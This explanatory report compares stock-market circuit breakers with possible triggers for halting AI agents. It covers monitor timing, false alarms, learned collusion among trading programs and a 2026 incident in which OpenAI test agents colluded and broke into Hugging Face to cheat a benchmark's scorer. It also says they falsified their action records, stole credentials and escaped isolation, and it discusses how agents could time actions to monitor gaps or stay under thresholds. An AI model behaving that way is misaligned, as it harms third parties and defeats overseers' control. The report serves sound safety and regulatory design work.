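The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, sets out the current rule. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous close (Level 1), all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent (Level 2) stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading, from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day.

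If the index closed yesterday at 6,000, today's three levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Suppose it falls to 5,580 at 11:00 a.m. Trading stops until 11:15. If the index then recovers to 5,700 and falls back to 5,580 at 2:00 p.m., trading continues, because the day's Level 1 halt has already happened. The next halt comes at 5,220, if the index reaches it before 3:25. After that, only a fall to 4,800 would stop trading.

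A trading halt can start late if the index that triggers it relies on old prices. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, described how this happened on 9 March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down 7 per cent at about 9:10 a.m., before regular trading began. The index uses the latest regular trade in each stock, so a stock that has not yet traded that day counts at the previous day's price. Three seconds after the 9:30 opening, 169 of the 369 index stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had still not traded, and the index was down only 5.6 per cent. It did not reach the 7 per cent trigger until 9:34:13. Connault found that the halt would have begun at 9:30:01 if the index had used up-to-date prices. Old prices had distorted the index in the same way in 1987.

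An industry task force considered basing the trigger on something that trades continuously, such as the E-mini or the same fund. According to the MWCB Working Group, the task force kept the index, which it judged reliable enough.

### The rule for single stocks

Limit up-limit down compares a stock's price with a moving reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. The permitted band around it depends on the stock.

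| Class of stock | Width of the band on each side |
|---|---|
| Members of the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (an index of large companies) and some exchange-traded funds, above $3 | 5 per cent |
| Most other stocks above $3 | 10 per cent |
| Stocks from $0.75 to $3 | 20 per cent |
| Stocks below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 per cent, whichever is less |

The bands for large stocks double in width during the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heavy.

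If a large stock has averaged $100, no exchange may execute a trade in it below $95 or above $105. Suppose bad news leads sellers to offer shares at $95, the lowest price the rule allows, while the best bid is $93. The stock is now in what the rule calls a limit state. If buyers take all the shares offered at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes and then holds a reopening auction. The 15-second wait acts as a second test, because a mistaken order can briefly push a stock to the edge of its band, but other traders will usually clear it before the time is up.

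Because the reference price moves, a stock can fall a long way without a pause. A stock that lost a steady 1 per cent a minute would trade roughly 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, which is inside a 5 per cent band, and after an hour it would have lost about 45 per cent. The market-wide rule has the same weakness over days, because it measures each day's fall from the previous close. An index that fell 6 per cent a day for five days would lose 27 per cent without triggering a halt.

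Both rules therefore measure speed, which suits a feedback spiral but can miss a slow, persistent malfunction. An AI agent that pushed a bond or a share down by half a per cent an hour would set off neither kind of trigger, however long it continued.

### How experience corrected the thresholds

Regulators arrived at the present trigger levels by revising earlier ones, not by calculation, after events had shown that some were too high and others too low. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current rule permanent, gives the history.

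| Levels introduced | What the rule measured | Thresholds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Points lost by the Dow | 250 and 400 | Rising share prices made the same number of points an ever smaller fall |
| 1997 | Points lost by the Dow | 350 and 550 | Both halts occurred on 27 October 1997, after falls of 4.5 and 7 per cent |
| 1998 | Percentage fall in the Dow, converted into points once a quarter | 10, 20 and 30 per cent | No halt in May 2010, when the market fell about 9 per cent |
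| 2013 (approved in 2012) | Percentage fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | 7, 13 and 20 per cent | Level 1 halts on four days in March 2020 |

The Dow's rise has exposed the flaw in the 1988 rule. The index closed at 52,231.89 on 10 November 2026, according to etnet's *《外圍焦點》英倫銀行金融政策委員會委員發表講話* (2026), a Hong Kong market bulletin, so a 250-point fall would be less than half of 1 per cent.

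The exchanges raised the point drop that would trigger a halt in early 1997, and the Dow reached it that October. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after a 350-point loss, then resumed, and the loss grew to 550 points. By the following spring, according to an SEC record that Connault quotes, the consensus was that the halt "was needless at best, and inappropriately halted trading". The exchanges then switched to percentage triggers and set them high. Twelve years later, the flash crash came within a percentage point of the lowest trigger without reaching it. Connault writes that most people thought a halt would have been better that time.

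Market-wide halts under the system of 7, 13 and 20 per cent levels were first triggered in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index closed below the halt level on the first three days, down 7.6, 9.5 and 12 per cent, and recovered to a loss of 5.2 per cent on the fourth. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market. The SEC agreed that they had worked mechanically and had apparently done no harm, but called the evidence on volatility "not conclusive".

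A fall of a fixed percentage is also more unusual at some times than at others. In the first three weeks of February 2020 the index moved about 0.7 per cent on an average day, so a 7 per cent fall was ten times the usual movement. The index rose 4.6 per cent on 2 March and fell 2.8 per cent on 3 March, and a 7 per cent fall was only about twice the average of those two movements. The index then crossed the 7 per cent threshold four times in eight trading days, after not reaching it for more than six years. A trigger that widened with recent volatility would have stopped trading less often in March 2020, but it would also have allowed the largest falls when the market was under most strain.

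Nobody has adopted such a trigger for the whole market. The exchanges also considered whether a large number of single-stock pauses should set off a market-wide halt, but kept price as the only trigger. The Working Group rejected a lower first level of 5 per cent because the industry remembered what had happened when triggers were too low. How the rule is maintained did change in 2022. Under the SEC's order, the exchanges must report within six months of any halt. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls 5 per cent, even if trading does not halt, so near misses now provide evidence about the threshold.

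The exchanges took about 25 years and three revisions to settle on trigger levels, even though they were using a quantity that everyone could already measure precisely. Designers of an AI trigger would start without such a quantity.

### What could stand in for price

Price works well as a trigger because a fall in price is itself a large part of the harm. Everyone also sees the same price almost at once, and decades of records show how far it moves on ordinary days. Most signs of trouble among AI agents, however, could equally be signs of success.

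*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the fullest list of quantities that might trigger a circuit breaker. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first arise from many less capable agents working together. The paper proposes that such agents trade with one another inside a controlled economy with monitored gates to the outside world, and it includes circuit breakers among the safeguards.

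One possible signal is a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents. The hot-potato trading of May 2010 would have shown up clearly as such a rise. But transactions also jump when a shop holds a sale or a popular new product appears. Comparing the amount traded with the change in each agent's holdings would help separate the two cases, because hot-potato trading leaves holdings almost unchanged, while genuine purchases transfer goods to new owners.

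Another candidate is an unusual hold on resources, such as computing power, by one group of agents. The group could crowd out others or resist attempts to control it. But a company that wins a large contract would look much the same for a while, and the measure depends on knowing which agents belong together. A third candidate is the rate at which new tools appear, a tool being software that an agent can call on. A sudden burst might mean that agents are building abilities nobody has tested, or that a developer has released a better model for writing code.

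The paper adds separate triggers for sudden growth in ability, including how fast an existing agent creates new ones and a jump in success on standard tests. In response, the operators could quarantine the agents concerned and ration their resources. In an emergency, they could also switch off the most dangerous functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

The responses are graded, which improves on a rule that can only stop everything or nothing. Milder responses would make each transaction more expensive or limit how often particular fast-moving agents could send requests. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity. A halt would automatically send the anomaly to analysts, and full operation would resume once they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds for these steps and do not test them, and they acknowledge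 that many of their measures still need development.

All three circuit-breaker indicators measure growth or concentration, so, like price, they can miss a failure that barely changes overall activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy of agents carries out 10,000 transactions a minute and one agent starts making an extra, bad payment every minute. The total rises by 0.01 per cent. If the same flaw in a foundation model affects 100 firms' agents, the total rises by 1 per cent, which is still well within an ordinary day's variation. Detecting such a failure requires checking what the transactions are for.

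An agent may also learn where the threshold is. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it for control, and predicts that advanced agents will spread out bursts of transactions to stay just below a fixed limit. It therefore recommends triggers that change over time and that participants cannot see, much as a firm does not know what an auditor will check. US regulators instead published their thresholds after 1987, because unpredictable stops had frightened investors into selling. Hidden triggers are better suited to the mild responses, since a brief limit on a few agents' requests is unlikely to start a panic, whereas an unpredictable full halt might well start one.

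### The data a regulator would need

A regulator can use these indicators only if it can observe agents separately from everything else. If several hundred firms sold the same bond one morning, ordinary trading records might show the firms, the amounts and the times. To know whether a foundation model was at fault, the regulator would also need to know which orders came from AI agents, which model and version each agent ran on, and what each had been told to do.

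One useful measure would be each model's share of the selling. Suppose agents built on a certain model usually account for 20 per cent of sales in a market, and today they account for 70 per cent. That suggests a fault in the model, or false news that the model handles badly, since in a general panic people and agents built on other models would be selling heavily too. The measure would need some care, because agents react faster than people, so their share may jump in the first seconds of any crash.

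Tomašev and colleagues describe the records that would make this possible. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identifier that nobody could forge, listed in a central directory and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. A log that no one could alter would record each action and the main reasons for it, and a standard format would capture the instructions the agent received and the tools it used. They propose this for a controlled economy that admits only registered agents, whereas the financial sector would have to add it to thousands of existing systems.

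The data UK authorities collect is much slower and coarser. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 sets out the Financial Policy Committee's plans to build up its monitoring of AI risks. The main public source so far is a survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered the latest one, that only 105 completed it in full, and that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. A survey can show that the use of agents is spreading, but it can't detect that they are malfunctioning as it happens.

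Incident reports come closer. The FCA confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in a speech for "better incident reporting, monitoring and follow up", as LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reported. These reports would arrive after the event, so they could not trigger a halt, but they would help in deciding where to set the trigger, much as a 5 per cent fall in the stock market now prompts a review.

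The Bank's way of responding also suits slow problems. Hall told MPs in October 2025 that if the Bank spotted something worrying, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators, according to Commons. That is sensible when a risk builds up over months, but a trigger needs continuous data and a response agreed in advance.

### Learned collusion

A price trigger would miss some failures even with perfect data, because they move prices too little. In learned collusion, for example, trading programs learn to compete less with one another without being told to or exchanging messages.

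The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in a simulated market in 2024. Their traders were Q-learning programs, like some of the investors in the European Central Bank's mutual fund experiment. In each round, the programs received some information about an asset's true value and chose how much to buy or sell. Other traders bought and sold at random, and the price depended on everyone's combined orders. The programs' only instruction was to make money, and they played a very large number of rounds.

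Hall (2024) summarised the findings in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter. In some conditions the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel would have. Prices also carried less information about what the asset was worth, and the market became less liquid.

An example much simpler than the economists' model shows why traders can earn more by buying less. Four traders know that an asset priced at 100 is really worth 110. Each unit that any of them buys raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 2 units, which is the best choice given what the others are buying. The price rises to 108, and each makes 2 × (110 − 108) = 4. The group would make the most by buying 5 units in total, or 1.25 each. The price would then rise to only 105, and each would make 1.25 × (110 − 105) = 6.25.

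Economists often score collusion by how far profits have moved from the first of these outcomes to the second:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ₙ) / (*π*ₘ − *π*ₙ)

Here *π* is the profit a trader actually makes, *π*ₙ is the profit under competition and *π*ₘ is the profit in a perfect cartel. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If each of the four traders made 6, the score would be (6 − 4) / (6.25 − 4), or about 0.89.

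Each trader can gain by cheating for one round. If the other three hold back, the fourth does best by buying 3.125 units, which earns it about 9.8. The price then rises to about 106.9 instead of the 105 the others expected. If they respond by competing fully for the next two rounds, the cheater makes 4 in each instead of 6.25, so it loses 4.5 after gaining only 3.5. A program that has been through this often enough learns to hold back. Hall reports that the simulated traders learned such price-trigger strategies when there was little random trading in the market.

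When there was a lot of random trading, the price could not reveal which program had cheated. The programs still made excess profits, this time because they had learned to be too cautious, like the mutual fund investors who left too often after a few losses. Caution hurt those investors, but it raises the programs' profits at other people's expense because all the programs share it.

In the example, the price moves by 8 per cent when traders compete and by 5 per cent when they collude, so collusion is less likely to cross a threshold on price movements. A better sign of collusion is that prices take too long to reflect news. If the asset's true value becomes known a week later, the price will already have made four-fifths of the adjustment in a competitive market but only half in a collusive one. On a single day, nobody could tell this delay from ordinary uncertainty about the news, so a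 supervisor would have to investigate by comparing prices and profits over many days.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for circular trades and for clusters of supposedly independent agents that fix prices. This could catch agents that deal with one another, but it would be less useful against the programs in the simulation, which traded in a common market and needed no information except its prices.

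### Failures that stay hidden until a shock

Hall described what might go wrong using two imaginary trading programs, which pose different problems for a trigger. The first, Val, estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the price is too low. Val might be very good at this and still be fragile. Hall compared it with an image-recognition system that correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with great confidence after researchers altered the image too slightly for people to notice. A tiny change in market prices might likewise turn Val's "buy" into a "strong sell". A manager watching could not easily tell whether Val had made an error or found something real in the data.

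The second program, which Hall called Flo, makes money by predicting what other traders will do next. Such a program might learn to collude. It might also learn that it profits most in unstable markets, which would give it an incentive to make any outside shock worse. This would not show in its trading on a normal day. When a shock came, prices would fall faster than they should and a price trigger would stop the market, but the reading would look the same as in any other crash.

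For both programs, the useful measurements are those made before they trade. Hall recommended testing them in simulated markets alongside other agents, using scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and looking for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. Testing would have to continue, because a program that keeps learning may change. He also wanted firms to set internal loss limits and keep a kill switch under human control. He acknowledged that a program might learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to follow the rules, in which case its good behaviour in a test would prove little.

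Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said he saw nothing of the kind in the markets of 2024. Firms then mostly used the technology to look for trading signals and left the trading to simpler programs. He was still concerned in November 2026, when Jakubowski reported his warning about collusion among autonomous agents. The evidence for collusion still comes from simulations with simple learning programs. These simulations show that profit-seeking alone can produce collusion, which is a reason to look for it. They don't show how often it would happen among large commercial agents that differ from one another and face human rivals.

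### How many alarms would be real

Dangerous events are rare, so even an accurate indicator would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose sector-wide malfunctions occur on one day in 1,000, and an indicator detects 90 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. These numbers are invented, but they would be good for a new instrument.

Over 100,000 days there would be 100 real events, and the indicator would catch 90. It would also give a false alarm on 1 per cent of the 99,900 ordinary days, or 999 times. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 per cent, would be real, so an official who saw one would be right to think that probably nothing was wrong.

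The share of alarms that would be real depends heavily on how common real events are, which nobody knows for AI agents. The table shows this share for a detection rate of 90 per cent.

| Real events | With false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary days | With false alarms on 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 100 | 48 per cent | 90 per cent |
| One day in 1,000 | 8 per cent | 47 per cent |
| One day in 10,000 | 0.9 per cent | 8 per cent |

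The stock market has far fewer false alarms than this. From the first rule in 1988 until the SEC's order of March 2022, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on five days out of roughly 8,400. Even if all five halts had been mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.06 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would have meant more than 80 mistaken halts. The exchanges kept the rate this low by setting thresholds so high that the rule did not halt trading during the flash crash.

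Adding more indicators does not automatically help. If a regulator watches ten, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and acts when any one goes off, it will act on nearly 10 per cent of ordinary days. Requiring two indicators to go off together works better. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10,000 days. Detection drops from 90 to 81 per cent, but 89 per cent of the alarms are now real.

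Their errors would probably be related, though. A busy shopping day might raise both the number of transactions and the use of computing power. If a false alarm on one measure coincides with a false alarm on the other half the time, only 14 per cent of the joint alarms are real. A designer should therefore combine measures that have different innocent explanations, such as a burst of transactions and a rise in failed or disputed payments.

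The more often a system checks an indicator, the lower the false-alarm rate of each check must be. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so a system that runs a separate test every minute can raise a false alarm in only about one test in 39,000 if the daily chance of a false alarm is to stay at 1 per cent. For agents that work around the clock, the limit would be about one in 143,000. The 15-second wait in limit up-limit down is one way to meet such a standard, since it ignores readings that do not last.

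These figures support graded responses. At 8 per cent, there are about eleven false alarms for each real one, so an automatic full halt is worthwhile only if stopping a real event prevents more than eleven times the harm that a needless halt causes. A temporary limit on how many requests an agent can send does much less harm, so a weak alarm may justify it while someone investigates. The threshold for stopping a whole sector should be much more extreme, or should require several signs at once.

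A regulator could measure how often an indicator gives false alarms by running it for a time without letting it stop anything. But by a standard statistical rule of thumb, it would have to run for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm before the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 0.1 per cent of days. Developers would replace the underlying foundation models many times before the trial ended. An exchange can test a new price threshold on old market data in an afternoon, but no such records exist for agents that have not been built yet.

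## Acting before the harm is done

An accurate trigger can still fire too late to prevent harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) worked out how fast a monitor must be to keep an AI agent within safe limits, and which harms no monitor can prevent. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write only for themselves. They describe the paper as preliminary and use illustrative parameters throughout. Their model helps explain how speed, accuracy and harm depend on one another, but it cannot measure how safe any real agent is.

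### The race to the limit

The model represents an agent's risk at any moment as a short list of numbers. For a trading agent, these might be the size of its positions and its leverage, which is how much it has borrowed relative to its own money. The agent is in its safe range while every number is below its limit. Normally the numbers fluctuate around their usual levels. When the agent malfunctions, perhaps because someone has fed it false data or it has found a way to game its objective, at least one number starts to climb. Monitors take imperfect readings, and only at intervals.

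| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's trading example |
|---|---|---|
| *g*₀ | Distance from the usual level to the limit | 2 |
| *ν* | Speed at which a faulty agent climbs towards the limit | 0.1 per second |
| *T*ₑ = *g*₀ / *ν* | Escape time, which the climb takes to reach the limit | 20 seconds |
| Δ | Time between readings | 0.1 seconds |
| *α* | Tolerated level of false alarms | 0.001 |
| *K* | Evidence of a fault that each reading provides | 0.2 |
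| *τ* | Reaction time, from the alarm until the control takes effect | 0.05 seconds |

On average, a fault begins half an interval before the next reading. The monitor then gains *K* units of evidence per reading and raises the alarm when it has ln(1/*α*) units, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected time to detect the fault is therefore

Δ × (½ + ln(1/*α*) / *K*)

In the example, ln(1/0.001) is about 6.9, so detection takes about 35 intervals, or 3.5 seconds. Adding the reaction time gives 3.55 seconds, well under the 20-second escape time. By then the agent has covered less than a fifth of the distance to the limit.

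If the monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, it needs more than 17 minutes to gather the same evidence, and the agent passes the limit before the second reading. With the other numbers unchanged, the monitor must take readings no more than about 0.57 seconds apart. Nagaraj and Lee call this requirement the Nyquist condition, after the engineering principle that precise samples cannot make up for sampling too rarely. They note that checking leverage once a minute is useless against an agent that can pass its limit in seconds.

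Reducing false alarms also slows detection. Lowering *α* from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the evidence the monitor needs and raises the detection time to about 7 seconds. The monitor would still catch the agent in the example before it did harm, but it might not catch a faster one in time.

The 20 seconds count only the steady climb. The agent's risk also moves at random, so it can reach the limit sooner. If *w* is the total delay and *s* is the standard deviation of the random movement over one second, the chance that the agent has passed the limit before the control takes effect is

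*q*(*w*) = Φ((*νw* − *g*₀) / (*s*√*w*)) + exp(2*νg*₀ / *s*²) × Φ((−*νw* − *g*₀) / (*s*√*w*))

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The paper's example gives no value for *s*. With an invented value of 0.2, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 after 3.55 seconds, 8 per cent after 10 seconds and 33 per cent after 15. A halt that takes only half the escape time would still fail about once in twelve attempts, so a designer needs a wide margin.

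### Faults that monitors miss

A monitor that needs 3.5 seconds to confirm a fault will usually miss an agent that misbehaves for one second and then returns to normal.

Others do not change anything the monitors measure. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count its destructive operations, such as overwriting code, but do not record what it overwrites. If the agent starts overwriting the company's main code instead of a scratch copy, at the same pace, the count does not change. A single monitor that recorded the targets would help, but more counters would not.

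Extra monitors also add little if they share a source of error. If each monitor's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *N* monitors has variance *σ*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *N*). With *r* = 0.5, going from one monitor to five reduces the variance by 40 per cent, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50 per cent. The errors of five programs that all read the same activity log may be even more strongly correlated, since one falsified log misleads them all.

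An agent or an attacker might also corrupt some of the monitors. Using the median reading instead of the average protects the result as long as fewer than half are corrupted. However, the median takes about 57 per cent longer than the average to reach the same certainty, so detection in the trading example would take about 5.5 seconds.

Suppose five monitors each take a reading every ten seconds. Nagaraj and Lee show that the average time needed to gather the evidence is the same whether the monitors take their readings together or in turn, but taking turns shortens the longest gap between readings from ten seconds to two. Because an agent could learn a regular schedule and act in the gaps, Nagaraj and Lee recommend shifting each reading slightly at random, which keeps the gap to at most four seconds.

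They also recommend monitoring what an agent attempts as well as what it achieves. A control that limits an agent's leverage hides the agent's repeated attempts to borrow more, but a log of its draft orders would show them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The harm from exceeding a limit of this kind can be reversed. A bank can sell an oversized position, perhaps at a loss, and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. By contrast, nobody can recall a leaked document. Whether a harm can be reversed also depends partly on the rules. In May 2010, for example, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the close.

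Nagaraj and Lee treat an irreversible act as an instantaneous event that arrives at random, at an average rate of *L* a day. To find the chance of at least one such act in *T* days, divide the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of no act in one interval is about 1 − *LT*/*n*, and the chance of none in the whole period is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches exp(−*LT*), so the chance of at least one act is

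1 − exp(−*LT*)

At a rate of 0.01 acts a day, or one every 100 days on average, the chance of at least one act in 90 days is 59 per cent. Halving the rate lowers the chance to 36 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would require a rate of about one act every 1,750 days.

A sector's rate of irreversible acts is the sum of its firms' rates. If each of 100 firms has an agent that commits an irreversible act once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the sector's rate is 0.01 a day. Each firm could reasonably consider its own agent safe, but the sector would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one such act within three months.

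Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, this chance is the same under every policy of detecting and reacting, so more monitors, faster readings and greater powers to intervene make no difference. Only prevention lowers *L*, by making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent beforehand. They argue that this is why trading desks set hard limits on order size at the gateway to the exchange, and why a firm should remove a customer-service agent's power to make payments instead of monitoring its payments.

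An agent that is safe with respect to its reversible limits may still carry a large risk of an irreversible event. In the paper's trading example, irreversible events arrive about once a week. Nagaraj and Lee count the agent as controllable because a 20-second escape time is much shorter than a week, but that judgement covers only its reversible limits. At a rate of one a week, the chance of at least one irreversible event in any given week is 63 per cent.

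### What a complete stop changes

The proof depends on Assumption 4.12 in the paper, that no control at run time affects the rate of irreversible acts. But a complete halt reduces that rate, *L*, to zero until the agent resumes, because an agent that can't act makes no payments. If a halt takes *h* days out of the period and the agent then carries on as before, the chance becomes 1 − exp(−*L*(*T* − *h*)). In the 90-day example, a 30-day halt lowers it from 59 to 45 per cent. A 15-minute halt lowers it by about 0.004 of a percentage point.

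Nagaraj and Lee anticipate this objection. They reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, and that the controller learns of an instantaneous act only when it happens. This is a good answer if the controller waits for the harm itself, but the controller can also halt an agent at earlier signs that it has gone wrong. Their run-time controls include revoking an agent's permissions, which blocks actions just as prevention does. Their simulations can't settle the matter, because the program draws the times of the irreversible acts without regard to what the controller does, so the risk is the same under every policy.

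Halting an agent early could greatly reduce the chance of irreversible harm, as a simple variation shows. Suppose an agent is harmless until it malfunctions, then commits irreversible acts at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, a figure invented for illustration. If someone permanently stops it half an hour after the malfunction begins, the chance that it has already committed at least one such act is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. If stopping it takes a day, the chance is about 91 per cent.

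If a halt is called early, the formula still gives the risk, but only for the time the agent was free to act. The theorem holds unchanged for a late halt, which can prevent further acts but can't undo those already committed. It also holds for an act that comes without warning, since no monitor could have prompted a halt in time. Only evidence from real agents can show how often irreversible acts come with a warning, and in the best-documented case so far there were weeks of warnings.

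### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software, and had no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an internal research model was mainly responsible. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

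*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

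The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had been set impossible tasks by mistake, and within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), they had a cheat that worked on any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, so they kept working on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The malfunction was persistent, but it also spiralled. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined in.

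| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents inside OpenAI's systems |
| 26 May | Agents write a file to an outside platform for the first time |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff notice unusual agent activity while repairing an internal system and open a security incident |
| 6 July | Staff bring a rebuilt system online |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
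| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining copy of a model from the same family |

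Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, gave an earlier start date for the attack, 9 July, and counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents were already gathering the means to break in by then. OpenAI's date of 11 July is when they are first known to have obtained data.

Some of the harm was irreversible. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took passwords and access keys. Replacing a stolen key makes it useless, and Hugging Face had already replaced at least two by the time OpenAI got in touch, but nobody can make the copied code private again.

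The attack had been over for six days when OpenAI began to stop the test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, credits Hugging Face with ending the attack two days after detecting it. Wijk and colleagues point to another reason for the decline, and both accounts may be right. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and the attack had produced little that helped other agents cheat.

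The alert of 19 July came from a new round of activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack. Agents from another model had found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control. Ending the earlier agents' runs had stopped them but had not removed what they had made. After the alert, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

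### Seconds and days

Exchange pauses were much faster than OpenAI's response. The E-mini pause of 2010 began and ended within five seconds, while OpenAI took more than eight days after the first theft of data to begin stopping the test. The table separates the time needed to notice a problem from the time needed to act on it.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to react | Time available before serious harm |
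|---|---|---|---|
| US single-stock pause | 15 seconds at the edge of the price band | Automatic | Varies |
| Trading agent in Nagaraj and Lee's model | 3.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Hugging Face attack, from the first theft to OpenAI's alert | 8 days and 7 hours | 5 hours and 34 minutes | None |
| Hugging Face attack, from the security incident of 5 July | Staff had already noticed unusual activity | Nearly 14 days | 5 days and 9 hours |
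| OpenAI's new procedure | A notification within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity | A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | More than a day, by OpenAI's estimate |

The fourth row shows that OpenAI had time for an early halt. Five days before the first theft, its staff knew that agents had been behaving strangely. They rebuilt the affected system and closed the route the agents had used, but this did not remove the cause, and the agents found another way to the internet within two days. Halting the whole test on 5 July until someone understood what the agents were doing would probably have prevented the attack. But staff did not know then that an attack was coming, and they would have had to stop important research because of odd activity in a system that stored software.

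OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within half an hour that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Requiring a pause by default will cause many needless pauses when real events are rare, but pausing a test is far less disruptive than closing a stock market.

The new monitors read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says that if the monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If the team had taken an hour to respond, it would have had at least 23 hours to spare. OpenAI made its estimate after learning what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work.

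The investigators found that agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. But the agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A monitor that read the reasoning might therefore have caught them, though this method might stop working once agents learn that their reasoning is being read.

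If each reading reveals little, a monitor must take readings often to make use of a day's warning. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, the monitor needed about 35 intervals to reach a reliable conclusion. If a monitor of the same quality had 24 hours, and staff needed one hour to react, it would have to take a reading about every 39 minutes. Even a careful weekly security review would be far too slow.

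### Delays between decision and effect

A designer can slow down the harm instead of speeding up the halt. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem assumes that an irreversible act takes no time. They point out that the theorem no longer holds if a mandatory settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged process puts time between starting an act and making it final. Once that time is longer than it takes to detect a fault and react, the act becomes much like a reversible one. They count such delays as prevention because someone has to build them in before the agent runs.

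Suppose a faulty agent makes one bad payment a minute and its bank needs 60 minutes to notice and stop it. Without a delay, the bank loses 60 payments. If it holds every payment for 45 minutes, it loses the first 15 and can cancel the rest. If it holds them for more than 60 minutes, it can cancel them all. So a hold shorter than the detection time still prevents some of the harm, and extending the hold further once it exceeds that time adds no protection.

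The hold works only if the bank can see the payments while they wait. If the bank learns of the fault from customers' complaints about missing money, a 45-minute hold will also delay the complaints by 45 minutes, and the bank will still lose 60 payments. The monitor must therefore watch what the agent attempts, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend for other reasons. The agent must also have no way around the hold. Delaying approved internet connections would have done little in July, because OpenAI's agents used unapproved ones.

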